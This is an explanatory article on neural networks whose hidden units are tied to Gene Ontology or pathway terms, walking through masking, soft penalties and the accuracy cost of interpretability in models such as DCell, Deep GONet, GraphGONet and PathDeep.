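# Neural networks whose units are fixed to Gene Ontology or pathway terms: design, interpretability and the cost in accuracy

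## How a gene database becomes a network with named units

A biologically informed network is a neural network whose units and connections follow a biological database. Each hidden unit is named after a gene, a biological process or a pathway (a curated set of genes or proteins that act together). In the strictest designs, two units connect only if the database links the genes, processes or pathways they are named after. Researchers use these networks to predict a phenotype from measurements of thousands of genes. A phenotype is an observable trait, such as whether a tissue sample is cancerous or how long a patient survives.

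The design is meant to make neural networks easier to interpret. A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a non-linear function. In a dense network, every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, so each hidden unit mixes all of the genes and doesn't correspond to anything biologists have a name for. Such a network may well tell tumours from healthy tissue, but a doctor who wants to know why it labelled a particular biopsy malignant can only look at a very long list of numbers.

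Dense networks also tend to overfit, i.e. to learn the noise in their training data, because they have far more weights than a few hundred patients can determine. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, put the typical number of patient samples in the hundreds, against tens of thousands of genes in the human genome. Removing connections that have no biological support leaves fewer weights to learn. Researchers hope that this constraint will both give the units names and reduce overfitting, but they disagree about how well it works. Some report that naming the units reduces accuracy only slightly, some that biological wiring improves prediction, and others that any equally sparse wiring performs just as well.

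The approach is now common, at least in cancer research. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a systematic review by Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), included 86 papers from 2018 to 2024, 46 of them on cancer. The reviewers had trouble finding them all because the field has no standard name for these networks. "Visible neural network" and "biologically informed neural network" are the most common labels, but "knowledge-primed", "knowledge-guided" and "knowledge-based" often mean the same thing, and the abbreviation BINN is also used for unrelated models. *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference* (2026) still uses both main names.

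### The measurements

The usual input is gene expression, the amount of RNA a cell makes from each gene, which roughly indicates how active the gene is. A microarray measures this with probes, short DNA sequences that each target a region of one or several genes. *Deep GONet* (Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2021) used a microarray collection for cancer detection that has 54,675 probe readings for each of 22,309 samples, an unusually large number of samples for this field. RNA sequencing, the newer method, reads the RNA molecules directly and gives a similar number of values per sample.

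Mutation data come from sequencing a patient's DNA and list its differences from a reference genome, such as single swapped letters, deleted stretches and extra copies of genes. The simplest encoding is one number per gene, 1 for altered and 0 for unaltered. Some studies combine several kinds of measurement, so each gene has more than one input. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, describe the usual solution, a first hidden layer with one unit per gene, each connected only to that gene's measurements.

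Image networks exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. The order of gene readings in a row doesn't show which genes belong together, so anyone who wants to build gene groupings into a network has to get those groupings from another source.

### The databases

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a curated hierarchy of terms for what genes do, divided into three branches. Molecular function covers what a single gene product does, such as *DNA-binding transcription factor activity*. Cellular component covers where the gene product acts, such as the plasma membrane. Biological process covers the larger programme that the activity contributes to, such as DNA replication. GO has 39,906 terms, of which 25,699 are biological processes, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025).

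Most links between terms are either "is a" (a DNA-binding transcription factor activity is a transcription regulator activity) or "part of". Together they form a directed acyclic graph, in which every link points from a more specific term to a more general one and no path leads back to where it started. Unlike in a tree, a term can have several parents. General terms are near the root.

Genes enter the network through annotations, database records that each link one gene to one term and cite evidence for the link. Most genes have several annotations. A parent term inherits all the genes of its children, so a gene annotated to *DNA-binding transcription factor activity* also counts towards *transcription regulator activity* and every term above that. Terms near the root cover so many genes that their names convey very little.

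GO's curators removed 4,173 terms and added 768 between the November 2022 and July 2025 releases, so networks built on the two releases would have different units. The reviewed set of human annotations covers 84% of protein-coding genes, but only 47% have an annotation in all three GO branches.

The pathway databases start from biochemistry. Reactome's curators describe human biology reaction by reaction and group the reactions into pathways. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the September 2025 release has 11,630 gene products in 16,002 reactions, sorted into 2,825 pathways under 29 top-level headings such as the immune system. According to the paper, this is still only a fraction of human molecular physiology. KEGG, a Japanese project that dates from 1995, consists mainly of pathway maps that its staff draw by hand from published papers.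 It had 588 maps on 20 November (KEGG, 2026). MSigDB brings together 35,361 human gene sets from several sources, including 10,490 derived from GO, 1,839 from Reactome and others from KEGG. Selby and colleagues found KEGG and Reactome equally popular among network designers, with GO and MSigDB behind them.

The network omits much of this knowledge. Reactome records which protein acts on which, and in what order. As Thapa and colleagues point out, designers usually keep the hierarchy of pathway names but reduce each pathway to a list of member genes. The resulting network encodes membership but not the interactions between proteins or their order.

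### The masked layer

The step from database to network is a matrix of zeros and ones called a mask. For a layer that takes in a list of values x and produces a list of activations a, the formula is

a = f((M ⊙ W)x + b)

Here W is the matrix of weights, with one row per unit and one column per input, and b is the list of biases. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and f is the non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The entry of M in row j and column i is 1 if the database links input i to unit j, and 0 otherwise. M is called a hard mask because training adjusts W and b but not M, so a connection absent from the database stays at zero.

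A toy network with made-up numbers shows the mechanics. Take four genes and two specific terms, "sugar breakdown" and "fat breakdown", which share the parent term "energy production". Genes 1 and 2 have annotations to sugar breakdown, and genes 2 and 3 to fat breakdown. Gene 4 has no annotation at all. With sugar breakdown in the top row and fat breakdown in the bottom row, the mask and a possible set of weights are:

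```
        gene:  1    2    3    4
M      =     [ 1    1    0    0  ]
             [ 0    1    1    0  ]

W      =     [ 0.5  1.0  0.3 -0.8]
             [ 0.7 -0.4  0.8  0.9]

M ⊙ W  =     [ 0.5  1.0  0    0  ]
             [ 0   -0.4  0.8  0  ]
```

Suppose a sample has expression values of 2, 1, 2 and 3 for the four genes, and the two biases are −0.5 and −0.2. Then:

- sugar breakdown = 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5
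- fat breakdown = −0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.0

Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The parent term connects to both children, so its mask is (1, 1). With weights 0.6 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.1, energy production = 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.6. An output unit with weight 2 and bias −1 then gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a probability of about 0.55 that the sample is diseased.

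Gene 4 had the highest reading of the four but made no difference. Without the mask, the same weights would have given −0.3 for sugar breakdown, which ReLU turns into 0, and 5.1 for fat breakdown.

The masked network has 11 parameters: four weights and two biases for the specific terms, two weights and a bias for the parent, and one weight and a bias for the output. The dense version has 15. The difference is much larger at realistic sizes, since a specific term may have a few dozen genes out of twenty thousand. *Microbial Gene Ontology informed deep neural network for microbe functionality discovery* (Liu, Zhang and Imoto, 2023) describes a network with 131,619 trainable parameters that predicts disease from gut microbes. The dense networks used for comparison had between 788 million and 1.18 billion. Their layers were sized by the number of inputs, not by GO, so the mask may not account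 for the whole difference.

### One pathway layer or a whole hierarchy

Designers use masks in two main ways. The simpler design, used in PathDeep, has a single masked layer from genes to pathways, followed by ordinary dense layers. Thapa and colleagues compare the masked layer to the enrichment score, an older technique that uses a fixed formula to measure how strongly the members of a gene set cluster at one end of a ranking of all genes. Analysts used to compute these scores first and feed them to a predictor. The masked layer replaces the formula with weights that training can adjust, so some members of a pathway come to count for more than others. The dense layers let pathways combine in any way that helps prediction, but the units in these layers have no names.

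The other design uses named units in every hidden layer. Genes connect to specific terms, specific terms to their parents, and so on towards the root, with a mask at every step. DCell, P-NET and Deep GONet follow this design.

A hierarchy of this kind must be adjusted to fit into layers, so two teams that start from the same database can end up with rather different networks. Bourgeais and colleagues placed each GO term according to its longest path to the root. Every term then has at least one parent in the layer directly above, but its other parents may sit several layers higher, and connections between adjacent layers cannot represent those links. Liu and colleagues kept only the top six levels of GO. They moved genes with more specific annotations up to the matching ancestor at level six, and left genes with only more general annotations unconnected to that level. In Reactome, some branches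 end early, so *TRAPS* (2026), a model for predicting treatment assignment, copies a pathway forward into the next layer whenever its branch runs out. Its Reactome layers have 1,706, 656, 306 and 163 units.

Selby and colleagues counted 40 designs with a single level of pathways and 29 with several. The split is approximate, because their table lists DCell as single-level even though their text correctly describes it as having nested layers.

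### Hard masks and soft penalties

A network with a hard mask cannot use anything the database lacks, such as gene 4, however strongly it predicts the disease. This can exclude a lot of data. Liu and colleagues started with 22,927 common gut-microbe genes, found GO annotations for 8,010 of them, and dropped the rest for their comparison with other models.

A soft penalty is the gentler alternative. It keeps every connection but adds a charge to the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) for each weight without a counterpart in the database:

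loss = prediction error + α × Σ ‖W ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

The sum runs over the layers, and 1 − M selects the entries that a hard mask would delete. In the toy network those are 0.3, −0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Their squares sum to 2.03, so with α = 0.01 they would add about 0.02 to the loss. Training can keep such a weight if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

The number α sets how strict the penalty is. At zero the network is an ordinary dense one whose labels mean nothing, and at very high values the penalised weights shrink towards zero, which approximates a hard mask. Deep GONet uses this method, and its two kinds of weight are known as GO and non-GO connections. A soft penalty removes no parameters, so the toy network has 15 again. The unit called "fat breakdown" also receives some input from everything in the layer below, so its name describes it less accurately.

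### Built-in explanation and explanation after the fact

There are two general ways to explain a predictive model's output. A post-hoc method analyses a black-box model after it has been trained. It may fit a simpler model that imitates the black box, or trace a prediction back through the layers and give every unit an importance score, a number for how much it contributed. In *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020) used the second kind of post-hoc analysis on a network trained on gene expression. They identified the neurons and genes with the most influence on its predictions, then looked for matching biology. A self-explainable model needs no second step because its structure is the explanation. Decision trees and short lists of rules are the standard examples, and designers of biologically informed networks often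 claim that their models are self-explainable too.

The best-known argument for the second approach is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). It argues partly that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation of the model could be fairly accurate and still attribute the predictions to race, which the model never used.

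Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, an assumption that leads people to accept black boxes. On structured data with meaningful features, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well after preprocessing. In a project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the model and then correcting the data improved results significantly. A three-rule model predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product with more than 130 inputs. Rudin allows that some high-stakes problem may need a black box, but had not come across one.

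It is less clear how much of this applies to gene networks. Rudin counts a model as interpretable if its form obeys structural knowledge of the domain, which suits a masked network. But the evidence comes from problems with far fewer inputs than a microarray has, and Bourgeais and colleagues, who cite Rudin with approval, also say that trees, rules and sparse linear models generally do poorly on complex data with many dimensions. Rudin also suggests that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A network with a thousand named units far exceeds that limit, so researchers use importance scores to find the terms that mattered. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used a post-hoc method called DeepLIFT. Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanations apply to such rankings, even though the names are built into the network. The names also need some care, because training adjusts weights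 to improve predictions, regardless of what the units are called.

### Measures of performance

Claims about the cost of named units rest on a few standard scores:

- Accuracy is the share of samples that the model classifies correctly.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random diseased sample gets a higher score than a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
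- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision (the share of flagged samples that are truly diseased) holds up as recall (the share of diseased samples flagged) rises; its chance level is the proportion of diseased samples.
- The concordance index is for survival prediction: among pairs of patients whose order of death or relapse is known, it is the share that the model ranks correctly, again with 0.5 as chance.

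Accuracy and AUC can give different impressions of the same network, so a reader needs both. The inflammatory bowel disease data of Liu and colleagues have 163 patients and 56 controls, so labelling everyone ill would be right 74% of the time. Their GO-based network reached an accuracy of 79%, which is hardly better, but an AUC of 0.936, which is very good. Its recall of 100% and precision of 78% together imply that it also labelled around four in five of the healthy controls as ill. The network ranked people well, but the cut-off between ill and healthy was poorly placed.

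Of the papers reviewed by Selby and colleagues, 56 compared their model with methods other than neural networks, 54 with neural networks that had no built-in biological knowledge, and only 22 with another biologically informed design. The literature is therefore a better guide to how networks with named units perform against those without them than to which way of wiring the named units works best.

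## The view that named units cost little accuracy

Researchers who hold this view argue that clinicians can interpret a network with named units but not a dense one, so the network with named units is worth having as long as it predicts about as well.

Bourgeais and colleagues make this case for Deep GONet, their cancer-detection network. Doctors and patients should know why a model predicts a disease, since the reason can influence the choice of treatment. Researchers have to check that the predictions don't rest on artefacts in the data, and biologists may want to study the patterns behind a model that predicts well. Bourgeais and colleagues don't promise better accuracy. They suspect that biological knowledge, which earlier designs used mainly to improve performance, may not help a network learn very much.

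Trey Ideker, whose laboratory built DCell, similarly argued that doctors can't trust machine learning or use it well unless they know the basis for each prediction. Ideker's example, in UC San Diego's announcement of the model, is software that flags someone as a possible terrorist or suicide risk from their online behaviour, when nobody knows how it reached that conclusion.

### DCell

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018) presented DCell in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*. DCell is a network that predicts how well brewer's yeast grows after one or two genes are deleted. Its input for each gene is 1 if the gene is missing and 0 if it is present. Its hidden layers follow either GO or CliXO, a hierarchy that an algorithm infers from data on gene similarity.

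DCell represents each term with a group of 20 to 1,075 neurons, while most later designs use one neuron per term. Each group takes inputs only from its own genes and from the groups for its child terms, and sends outputs only to the groups for its parent terms. Every neuron in a child's group connects to every neuron in its parent's group. *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of notes on the DCell paper, repeats the paper's reason for using groups: parts of a cell often have several functions, and one neuron can't capture such a complex state.

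The training loss is also unusual. Most networks compare only the final output with the right answer. DCell adds a comparison at every term:

loss = E(root) + 0.3 × Σ E(t) + a penalty on large weights

The sum runs over every term t except the root. DCell calculates E(t) by predicting growth from the neurons of term t alone and measuring how far the prediction is from the observed growth. With only the root error, a group deep in the hierarchy would get a faint training signal, because the signal would have passed back through many layers. The extra errors give every group a direct signal, but they also train every group to predict the same thing, growth. The loss doesn't reward the "DNA repair" neurons for tracking how well the cell repairs DNA, so only their connections in the network link them to that term.

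Ma and colleagues report that DCell's predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. More relevant here, *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, a 2020 review, reports that DCell performed comparably to a network with no biological constraint. When the researchers rearranged the hierarchy as a control, DCell could no longer predict growth, according to UC San Diego's announcement. This suggests that the task needed the right grouping of genes and not just a small number of connections.

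DCell's tie with the unconstrained network is fairly strong evidence for this view, because the conditions favoured the unconstrained network. Chen and Lu (2018), in *Making deep learning models transparent*, point out that DCell had growth data on 23 million pairs of gene deletions, far more than most biomedical projects have, and that this greatly reduces the risk of overfitting. A dense network's extra weights are much less of a handicap with so much data, so the dense network should have been able to find anything important that the GO wiring excluded and predict more accurately than DCell. We can therefore infer little from this result about much smaller datasets, such as a hospital study with three hundred patients.

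DCell's readable structure also let its designers look up which parts of the cell a deletion affected. They ranked the terms by a score called relative local improvement in predictive power, and 484 terms (21%) accounted for 80% of the total importance for growth. Chen and Lu also describe checks on individual predictions. For example, DCell predicted that yeast would grow slowly without *REV7* and *RAD57*, two genes involved in DNA repair, and independent experiments confirmed this.

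The loss of accuracy from using GO may depend on what the network has to predict. The 2020 review also covers DeepGO, which predicts a protein's function from its amino acid sequence with a network constrained by the links between GO terms. DeepGO's designers later found that a network without the hierarchy could outperform it, and the review presents this as a sign of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in that task. However, the newer model also used each protein's similarity to proteins with known functions, so the hierarchy may not explain the whole gap.

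### How Deep GONet uses the Gene Ontology

Deep GONet applies the idea to human tissue. Earlier networks built on GO or pathways had at most two hidden layers. Bourgeais and colleagues wanted a deep network in which each hidden layer represented one level of the GO hierarchy and each unit represented one term.

They used the biological process branch, since the phenotype of a tissue depends on larger processes more than on what single molecules do. In the October 2019 release, 11,991 of its terms had a link to at least one of their measurements, spread over 19 levels. The deepest levels contain only a few very specific terms, and the terms at the top are too general to be of much use. After trying several ranges, the team settled on levels 7 to 2, which gave the best performance. Level 7, the most specific of these, became the first hidden layer:

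| Hidden layer | GO level | Units | Incoming connections | GO connections among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,574 | 86 million | 43,504 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,386 | 2.2 million | 1,709 |
| 3 | 5 | 951 | 1.3 million | 1,585 |
| 4 | 4 | 515 | 490,000 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 3 | 255 | 131,000 | 491 |
| 6 | 2 | 90 | 23,000 | 175 |

Only about 48,000 of the network's 90 million connections, or 0.05%, are GO connections.

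Although it would have been simpler to delete the remaining connections with a hard mask, Bourgeais and colleagues decided against it because GO records only what biologists know so far. Some of its links are missing or wrong, and a hard mask would have excluded the 33% of probes on their microarray that had no GO annotation. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods in genetics, similarly criticizes transparent networks in general because they can overlook relationships that nobody has clearly defined yet.

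So they kept every connection and put a soft penalty, called L_GO, on the non-GO ones:

L_GO = Σ ‖W ⊙ (1 − C)‖²

total loss = cross-entropy + α × L_GO

C marks the GO connections, as the mask M did in the toy network, and cross-entropy measures the prediction error. For each sample, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer, so it is large when the network assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. The penalty also doesn't apply to the connections into the output unit, because all the entries of C there are ones.

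As before, α sets how strict the penalty is. Because the penalty squares each weight, it penalizes a few strong connections much more than many weak ones. A hundred non-GO connections of weight 0.01 have the same total weight as one connection of weight 1, but they add only a hundredth as much to the penalty.

In the version of their trained network that Bourgeais and colleagues interpreted, the average GO connection was about a thousand times as strong as the average non-GO connection. But the network has nearly 1,900 non-GO connections for each GO connection, so the two kinds have a similar total weight. Many of the tiny weights presumably cancel out, since some are positive and others negative. The team also ranked the connections into each layer by strength and found most of the GO connections near the top, as they had hoped. However, the weakest GO connection into the first layer ranked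 33,041,190th, and a few non-GO connections were stronger than many GO ones despite the penalty on non-GO connections.

### What the names cost in Deep GONet

Bourgeais and colleagues tested the network on two datasets. The first is a microarray collection of 14,749 cancer samples and 7,560 non-cancer samples from 17 types of tissue. They trained on 17,847 of these and tested on the other 4,462. The second comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data, and contains RNA sequencing from 5,982 tumours of 11 types and 482 normal samples. On this dataset, the network had to identify the type of cancer as well as separate tumours from normal tissue. They tested it on one fifth of the samples, about 1,290.

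The most informative experiment varies α while everything else stays the same. For each value the team trained ten networks from different random starting weights and averaged their accuracy. On the microarray data the results were:

| α | Average accuracy | Average GO weight ÷ average non-GO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.945 | below 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.945 | below 10 |
| 0.01 | about 0.92 | about 1,000 |
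| 10 | 0.66 | about 10,000 |

At α = 10 the network follows GO almost perfectly, but it labels every sample as cancer, so its accuracy is just the share of samples that are cancer, 66%. Bourgeais and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions need some of the non-GO connections. Accuracy declines unevenly as α rises. At α = 0.1 some of the ten networks still reached about 90%, while others learned nothing and stayed at 66%.

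The most accurate networks give GO and non-GO connections similar weights, so their unit names mean almost nothing. Bourgeais and colleagues chose α = 0.01 as a compromise, and the network they interpret has an accuracy of 0.925. On the 4,462 test samples, that is about 335 errors, compared with about 245 at the best accuracy of 0.945. Making the names meaningful thus added roughly 90 errors, an increase of more than a third. The choice of test samples is unlikely to explain the difference, because with this many samples chance would typically shift an accuracy by only about 0.004.

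The team also compared Deep GONet with four standard methods. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, in this case a linear one. The fourth was a dense network with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 200 units. The error counts here follow from the reported accuracies:

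| Model | Microarray accuracy | Errors in 4,462 samples | TCGA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.951 | 219 | 0.962 |
| Support vector machine | 0.948 | 232 | 0.977 |
| XGBoost | 0.936 | 286 | 0.974 |
| Deep GONet | 0.925 | 335 | 0.970 |
| Random forest | 0.904 | 428 | 0.968 |

Bourgeais and colleagues call Deep GONet's performance "equivalent to classical deep learning and machine learning methods". For TCGA this seems fair. All five models are within 0.015 of each other, or about 20 test samples, and Deep GONet does slightly better than the dense network. But the task is easy, with every method scoring at least 96%, so it is a weak test of whether the constraint lowers accuracy.

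For the microarray data, "equivalent" is too generous, because Deep GONet made about 50% more errors than the dense network. The precision and recall figures imply that most of the extra errors were false positives. Deep GONet labelled about 168 of the 1,512 non-cancer samples as cancer, more than twice the dense network's 75 or so. The difference in missed cancers was smaller, at about 168 of 2,950 for Deep GONet and 142 for the dense network. Whether readable explanations are worth that many more false positives depends on what happens to a patient after a positive result, which an accuracy figure doesn't take into account.

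Deep GONet's reported AUC on the microarray data, 0.916 against 0.986 for the dense network, probably makes it look worse than it is. The 0.916 is exactly the average of Deep GONet's accuracy on cancer samples and its accuracy on non-cancer samples, which is what you get if you calculate the AUC from yes-or-no labels instead of predicted probabilities. The same is true of the AUCs for the random forest, the support vector machine and XGBoost, but not of the dense network's. It looks as though only the dense network's AUC came from probabilities. If so, it can't be compared fairly with the others, and the errors are the better guide.

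The support vector machine's results are perhaps the hardest to reconcile with this view. It beat Deep GONet on both datasets, and its linear boundary makes it easy to inspect, since each probe has a single weight. But a doctor can't read a list of 54,675 weights, and Deep GONet offers more than that. For sample 24509, a breast tissue sample that it classed as cancer with a probability of 0.99, Bourgeais and colleagues list the five most important GO terms in each layer. One term in the first layer concerns cell migration, which they connect to tumour cells invading the surrounding tissue. They also found that most of the influential first-layer units respond to their own terms' genes.

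### GraphGONet

Deep GONet's lists of important terms came from layerwise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method. Bourgeais (2022) therefore concedes in a doctoral thesis, *Interprétation de l'apprentissage profond pour la prédiction de phénotypes*, that the network isn't fully self-explaining. Bourgeais also notes that the network connects only adjacent layers, so it misses GO's longer-range links, including those between a gene and a general term near the root.

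*GraphGONet* (2022), by the same team, is an attempt to fix both problems. It treats GO as a graph, and calculates an activation for each term v from two ingredients:

- own(v) is a weighted sum of the expression of the genes annotated to v, plus a bias. Each term has its own weights for this.
- children(v) is the average activation of v's child terms, whichever levels they are on.

The activation is then

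h(v) = tanh(w_G × own(v) + w_N × children(v))

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A term without children uses tanh(own(v)). The numbers w_G and w_N are the same for every term in the network, so the links between terms need only two parameters in total. In Deep GONet each such link has a weight of its own. The calculation starts with the most specific terms and works up to the root.

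A selection layer then takes the activations of all the terms, keeps the fraction r furthest from zero, and sets the others to 0. The model adds a bias to the weighted sum of the remaining activations and converts the result to a probability in the usual way. An explanation is the list of selected terms, each with its activation multiplied by its output weight.

The toy network from earlier can illustrate this. Sugar breakdown had a total of 1.5 before the non-linear function, and fat breakdown 1.0, so tanh gives activations of 0.91 and 0.76. Energy production has no genes of its own. The average of its children is 0.83, and if w_N is 0.6, its activation is tanh(0.5) = 0.46. With r = 0.5 the selection layer keeps two of the three terms and drops energy production. Suppose the output weights are 1.5 for sugar breakdown and −0.5 for fat breakdown, with a bias of −0.4:

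- sugar breakdown contributes 0.91 × 1.5 = +1.36
- fat breakdown contributes 0.76 × −0.5 = −0.38
- the output is 1.36 − 0.38 − 0.4 = 0.58, or a probability of about 0.64

In this explanation, sugar breakdown pushed the output towards disease, and fat breakdown pushed it more weakly towards health. These contributions and the bias add up exactly to the output, so the explanation matches the model's calculation at this last step. Rudin's complaint that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere therefore doesn't apply here. But the explanation is exact only for the selected terms, and it doesn't show which genes or child terms gave sugar breakdown its activation of 0.91.

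GraphGONet covers much more of GO than Deep GONet, though not quite all of it. Bourgeais removed terms with no link to the measured genes. For the two public datasets, Bourgeais also had to cut the lowest level of the graph to fit the computer's memory, and connected the genes annotated there to the parent terms. This left 10,663 terms for the microarray data, compared with 4,771 in Deep GONet. The settings that Bourgeais, Zehraoui and Hanczar published with the *GraphGONet* code list 10,636 terms for TCGA, 8,288 of which have genes connected directly to them.

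GraphGONet also drops every gene without an annotation, which Deep GONet's soft penalty was meant to avoid. It keeps 67% of the microarray inputs and 33% of the TCGA inputs. Its best average accuracy on the microarray data was still 0.945, the same as Deep GONet's with no penalty. The unannotated probes seem to have mattered less for this task than Bourgeais and colleagues feared.

How much accuracy the names cost in GraphGONet depends mostly on how long an explanation the user will accept. Bourgeais varied r on the microarray data and trained ten networks for each value:

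| r | Terms kept per sample | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,663 | 0.937 |
| 0.1 | 1,067 | 0.945 |
| 0.0005 | 6 | 0.919 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 0.744 |

In Deep GONet, dropping nine tenths of the terms improved the predictions slightly. At r = 0.01, which leaves about 107 terms, accuracy was within 0.005 of the best. But an explanation with 107 entries is too long to take in, so Bourgeais used r = 0.001 for the explanations of individual patients. That leaves 11 terms on the microarray data, mostly from levels 7 to 10 of the hierarchy, and lowers accuracy by roughly another two percentage points. Deep GONet therefore loses almost no accuracy by having named units, and a modest amount when its explanations are kept short enough to read.

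As a control, Bourgeais also replaced the selection with a random one. On the microarray data, random selection was generally worse, and at the smallest r its accuracy fell to 0.661, the share of the majority class. On TCGA, random selection did as well as the real one for every r from 0.5 down to 0.01, and around a hundred random terms were enough to distinguish 11 cancers and normal tissue. Evidently many GO terms carry the same information about cancer type, which makes it harder to argue that the terms in an explanation are the ones that matter. However, Bourgeais's short explanations use a smaller r, at which the real selection performed better.

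In the 2022 paper, Bourgeais reports that GraphGONet is as accurate as the best non-explainable models. Bourgeais tested this by setting r to 0.01 and training GraphGONet and several standard methods on progressively smaller samples, from 17,847 down to 50 for the microarray data and from 4,136 down to 25 for TCGA. Every method did best with the most data. The curves for GraphGONet, the dense network and the support vector machine overlapped on both datasets, with the random forest slightly below them. A single decision tree, the only other model in the comparison that Bourgeais counts as interpretable, was on average more than ten percentage points behind the best model.

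The claim of equal accuracy is therefore better supported for GraphGONet than it was for Deep GONet, at least with a hundred or so terms. The overlapping curves also suggest that the constraint does not prevent overfitting, since GraphGONet did not become more accurate than the dense network as the number of samples fell.

The thesis has one dataset that was small to begin with, a cohort of fewer than 250 patients from the French company Oncodesign. The task was to predict which patients would respond to treatment, and the larger of the two groups made up 57% of the cohort. Bourgeais used cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn for testing. GraphGONet had an average accuracy of 0.78, the dense network 0.77, the support vector machine and the random forest 0.72 each, and the decision tree 0.62. The standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.10, so the gap of 0.01 between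 GraphGONet and the dense network is too small to be meaningful. GraphGONet's score may also be slightly too high, because r = 0.01 was the value that worked best on this same cohort. Still, these results show no sign that tying units to named terms reduced accuracy.

In the master's thesis *From Latent to Blatant Space*, Lieftinck (2025) tested a different kind of task using an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers and whose decoder reconstructs the input from that list. The data were 1,000 genes from 9,797 TCGA tumours of 32 types. The fully dense version had around 3 million weights, and the version built entirely from GO had around 10,000. When only the encoder followed GO, the autoencoder reconstructed the genes about as well as the dense version, but its compressed lists separated the cancer types noticeably less well. When only the decoder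 followed GO, reconstruction was worse.

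## The view that biological wiring improves prediction

Many designers expect a network that follows known biology not only to have units with readable names but also to predict better than a dense network, especially when there are few patients to learn from. They expect it to overfit less. With twenty thousand genes and three hundred patients, many combinations of genes will match the diagnosis by chance. A pattern that depends on combining two genes is more likely to be a coincidence if biologists have no evidence that the genes act together, so deleting the connections that combine them should remove more noise than signal.

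Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, doubt that the biology matters but agree that fewer connections can help a network generalise to new samples. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Bayer's crop division, write in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* that the network gives up the ability to represent almost any function in return for starting with assumptions that suit the biological system (an inductive bias). Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, consider a suitable inductive bias crucial when there are so many inputs and so few samples.

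A masked network has far fewer connections than a dense one, and biologists have some evidence for the connections it keeps. Either difference could improve predictions, and a comparison with a dense network can't show which one did. Separating them requires a control network with randomised wiring, which has the same number of connections assigned at random. If biological wiring helps, the masked network should predict better than both the dense network and the random one. The three best-known cases for this view, PathDeep, P-NET and BioVNN, all date from 2021 and pass these tests to very different degrees.

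### PathDeep

Park, Huang and Ahn (2021), in *Classification and Functional Analysis between Cancer and Normal Tissues*, built PathDeep to tell cancer from normal tissue by gene expression. They used 10,964 cancer samples and 8,167 normal ones, mostly from the public projects TCGA, TARGET and GTEx. The network takes 5,796 genes as input. Its single masked layer has 674 units, one for each Reactome pathway, and is followed by dense layers. The team split the samples into training and test halves 20 times, with 9,566 samples in each test set.

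PathDeep comes with two formulas for interpreting a trained network. The pathway index of pathway i in sample s is

P_i(s) = Σ_j W_ij × x_j(s) + b_i

where x_j(s) is the expression of gene j, W_ij is the weight of its connection to the pathway, b_i is the bias, and the sum runs over the pathway's genes. This is simply the unit's total before the non-linear function. In the toy network from the first section, the index of "sugar breakdown" was 1.5.

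The gene contribution index is

G_j = | (1/N) × Σ_s Σ_i W_ij × x_j(s) |

where the sums run over all N samples and all pathways that contain gene j. Because the weights are the same for every sample, the formula reduces to the gene's average expression multiplied by the sum of its weights, without the sign. For the single toy sample, gene 1 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and gene 3 scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Gene 2 scores only (1.0 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.6, although it feeds both pathways, because its two weights partly cancel.

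The index also doesn't account for whether a gene's expression differs between cancer and normal tissue, or for what the dense layers do with each pathway. A gene that is equally active in both kinds of tissue can therefore score highly. Even so, when Park and colleagues retrained the network on only the 57 top-scoring genes, it reached an accuracy of 0.9741, compared with 0.9484 for 57 genes picked at random. The highest-scoring gene, *PLA2G10*, is involved in fat metabolism, and earlier work had linked it to breast cancer growth. As a group, the top genes were most strongly associated with the step at which a cell commits to copying its DNA.

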